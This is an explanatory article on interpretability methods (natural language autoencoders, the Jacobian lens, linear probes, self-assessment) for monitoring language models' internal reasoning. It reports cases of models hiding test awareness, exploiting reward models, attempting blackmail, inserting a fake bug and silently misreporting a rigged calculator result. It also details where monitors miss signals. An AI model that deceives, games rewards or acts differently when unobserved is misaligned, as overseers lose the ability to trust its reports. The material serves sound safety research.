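Researchers who train a model to hide something know what to train a probe to find, but developers who inspect a new model before release may not. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that need no labels and used both on Claude. One describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and the other is the Jacobian lens. Probes take far less compute than the descriptions, which matters once a model has many users.

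### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both built from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair to minimise the error

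$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. They report the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the verbaliser drifted into garbled text even as the score improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a given text would be "thinking about". The pair then explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two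 models don't seem to have developed a private code.

Training pushes an NLA less strongly than the tuned lens towards predicting the model's output, because the NLA has to reconstruct the whole activation. But its reconstructions still miss at least 20% of the variance, and the reconstruction score depends most on whatever accounts for the most variance. A concept could therefore be very important to the model's computation but account for so little variance that omitting it hardly affects the score.

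To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token of the prompt. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The result is good evidence that the model uses what the descriptions capture in that setting, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

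### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its behaviour on the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether any description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

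By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, it never expressed suspicion in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual rates. The descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

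The 5% line comes from a small control of 50 internal coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, which is understandable because both were conversations about designing evaluations. But 2 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The claude.ai figure is more reassuring, although everyday conversations differ from coding tests in many ways besides not being tests.

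Two further experiments support the measure. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

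None of this turns 26% into a probability that the model believes it is being tested. The rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, because one flagged description is enough. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of being flagged, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

which reaches 26% when $p$ is only 0.6%. The judge also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model may recognise the style of a famous benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it now.

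Sampling tokens can also miss awareness that is clearly present. In the blackmail scenario, the suspicion appeared in the model's output more often than in the descriptions. If the suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about 28% of the time. Sampling only partly explains the gap, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not reveal it either.

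### False claims, layers and cost

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage on Korean royal history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

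Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Anthropic tries to confirm those claims by other methods before relying on them. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the original model never worked out. It receives only a single activation, which contains less information than the whole conversation, and this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

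What an NLA describes also depends on the layer it is trained on. One audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its trainers had taught to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because documents in its training data described an invented study that listed this among the things reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, and its descriptions referred to reward models and sometimes named the invented study. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the network described individual quirks but not the reason for them.

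The researchers also trained their NLAs at two thirds depth for three Claude models in their main evaluations. An auditor who used that depth on this model would have learned about the chocolate and missed the motive. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

Even at the better layer, an automated auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%.

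Reading every activation would take too much compute. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, compared with about 25,000 for the 50-token sample. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

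### Words that carry the reasoning

The Jacobian lens is cheaper to apply, because it needs only one matrix per layer, the average derivative mentioned earlier. For the residual vector $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and position $t$, the average covers the final vectors at that position and all later ones, over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

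Applying the logit lens to $J_l h_l$ then scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

Their main claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is that this small set of concepts carries much of the model's unwritten reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers and the model answers 8. To test whether it uses "spider", the researchers exchanged that word's share of the activation with the share of "ant". If $V$ holds the two words' directions as columns and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{+}h$, and the edited activation is

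$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8".

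*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that any model able to do two or three steps of reasoning in a single pass must compute intermediate concepts somewhere, so finding one such as "spider" in the middle layers is not surprising by itself. The more informative experiment compares the J-space with the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. Only about 10% to 15% of each direction's variance lay in the J-space.

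| Part of the concept's direction that the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

A probe trained on examples of a concept can score well by reading the large part of the direction that has little effect on these answers. Its score could then stay high even if the small part that drives the reasoning has changed.

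The J-space is also limited in size. About 25 token directions are active at a typical position, and they never account for more than a tenth of the activation's variance. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time. When it read a list of animals followed by colours, individual animals persisted as long as the list stayed on animals, then mostly disappeared within a few words of the switch to colours.

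This looks like the overwriting that the interference argument predicts, but each comma in the list has its own residual vector, so information about the animals may remain at the earlier positions while later positions stop retrieving it. A monitor that reads only the current token would miss that information either way.

Not all processing depends on the concepts in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space, in which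 case the lens would not show it.

In the blackmail scenario described earlier, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's awareness of being tested was therefore affecting its behavior. The model still declined in the great majority of cases, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so this awareness was not the only restraint.

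Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In tests they describe as preliminary, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

### Monitors on live traffic

A linear probe adds very little computation to running a model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token for each layer it reads, compared with roughly 16 billion for the model itself. Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs had particular difficulty with the shift from short to long inputs.

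Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can miss harmful text in a long conversation. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 5 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.25 in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.0025 in a 100,000-token one, so a threshold that works for short conversations misses the long one. Using the highest score instead keeps the signal at 5, but makes false alarms more likely as harmless text gets longer. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and about 10% for 100,000.

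Kramár and colleagues designed probes that worked better on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Combining probes with a language model that reads the text gave their best results for the computation used.

Companies also use probes to monitor the model's own conduct. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the developers did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Such a signal is enough for an alarm, but showing that the model "knows" in any stronger sense requires the controls for correlated features discussed earlier.

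Anthropic has also tried asking the model, which likewise takes little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to rate the conversation for potential harm. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. But the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

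Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and stored results from every layer. When Claude writes its assessment, its attention heads can therefore use middle-layer information from earlier positions, which a monitor that reads only the transcript cannot access. However, self-assessment relies on the model to answer honestly, which is a more reasonable assumption when the user is under suspicion than when the model is.

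### How far developers and the UK government trust these tools

Internal monitoring is becoming more urgent because written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

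Lindsey describes it as increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. NLA descriptions have included false claims and shown a motive at one layer but not at another, which are further reasons not to rely on NLAs alone.

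The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring as a whole, of which activation probes are only one part. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), warned that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

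### Remedies for a signal that fades

A monitor that reads one layer at one position will miss information that is readable only at other layers or positions. Developers have four main ways to reduce that risk.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read several layers | Content that is readable only at certain depths | More parameters to fit, so more labelled data | Labels that don't match the concept |
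| Read many positions | Signals that last only a few tokens | More chances of a false alarm | Whether the model still holds the idea |
| Refit after each model update | Directions that have moved | New activations and reliable labels | Behaviour that nobody has examples of |
| Add a text monitor | Evidence in the transcript that the probe misses, or false alarms from the probe | Another model call | Content that neither monitor detects |

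Reading several layers is the remedy with the most direct support. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, 21 ranked first in the lens output around 71% of the way through the network. The next step, 42, ranked first at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers, so no single layer is best for reading all three. The probes trained on the FIBS transcripts also combined six layers, although those experiments did not isolate how much the extra layers helped. Reading more layers adds very little computation for a linear probe, so it is usually the easiest remedy to adopt.

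Audits of Opus 4.6 give a reason to read many positions. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add". In another, the researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and its NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave that answer. A monitor that checked only the end of each message could have missed all these signals. A monitor can also record where a signal occurred and whether it persisted, to limit alarms about ideas the model has already rejected.

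Refitting matters because further training can change the representations that a probe reads. It is unclear how often developers need to refit. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from a snapshot of Claude taken before reinforcement learning or early in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these NLAs also seemed to work on the pretrained model and on other variants, but did not study this carefully. Refitting a linear probe takes little compute, so obtaining the labels is the harder part. A refitted probe can also end up detecting a different property, as in the secret-bit game, so there is reason to keep running the old probe alongside it on a fixed set of test cases.

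How much a text monitor adds depends on how a developer combines it with the probe. Suppose the probe catches 50% of harmful cases, the text monitor catches 60%, each has a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If either can raise an alarm, together they catch 80% of harmful cases and flag about 2% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they catch only 30% and flag 0.01%. Requiring agreement misses harmful thoughts that never reach the text, because the text monitor has nothing to detect and the probe's alarm isn't enough on its own. For those cases, the probe has to be able to trigger a closer investigation by itself, for example with an NLA on the few tokens where its score was highest.
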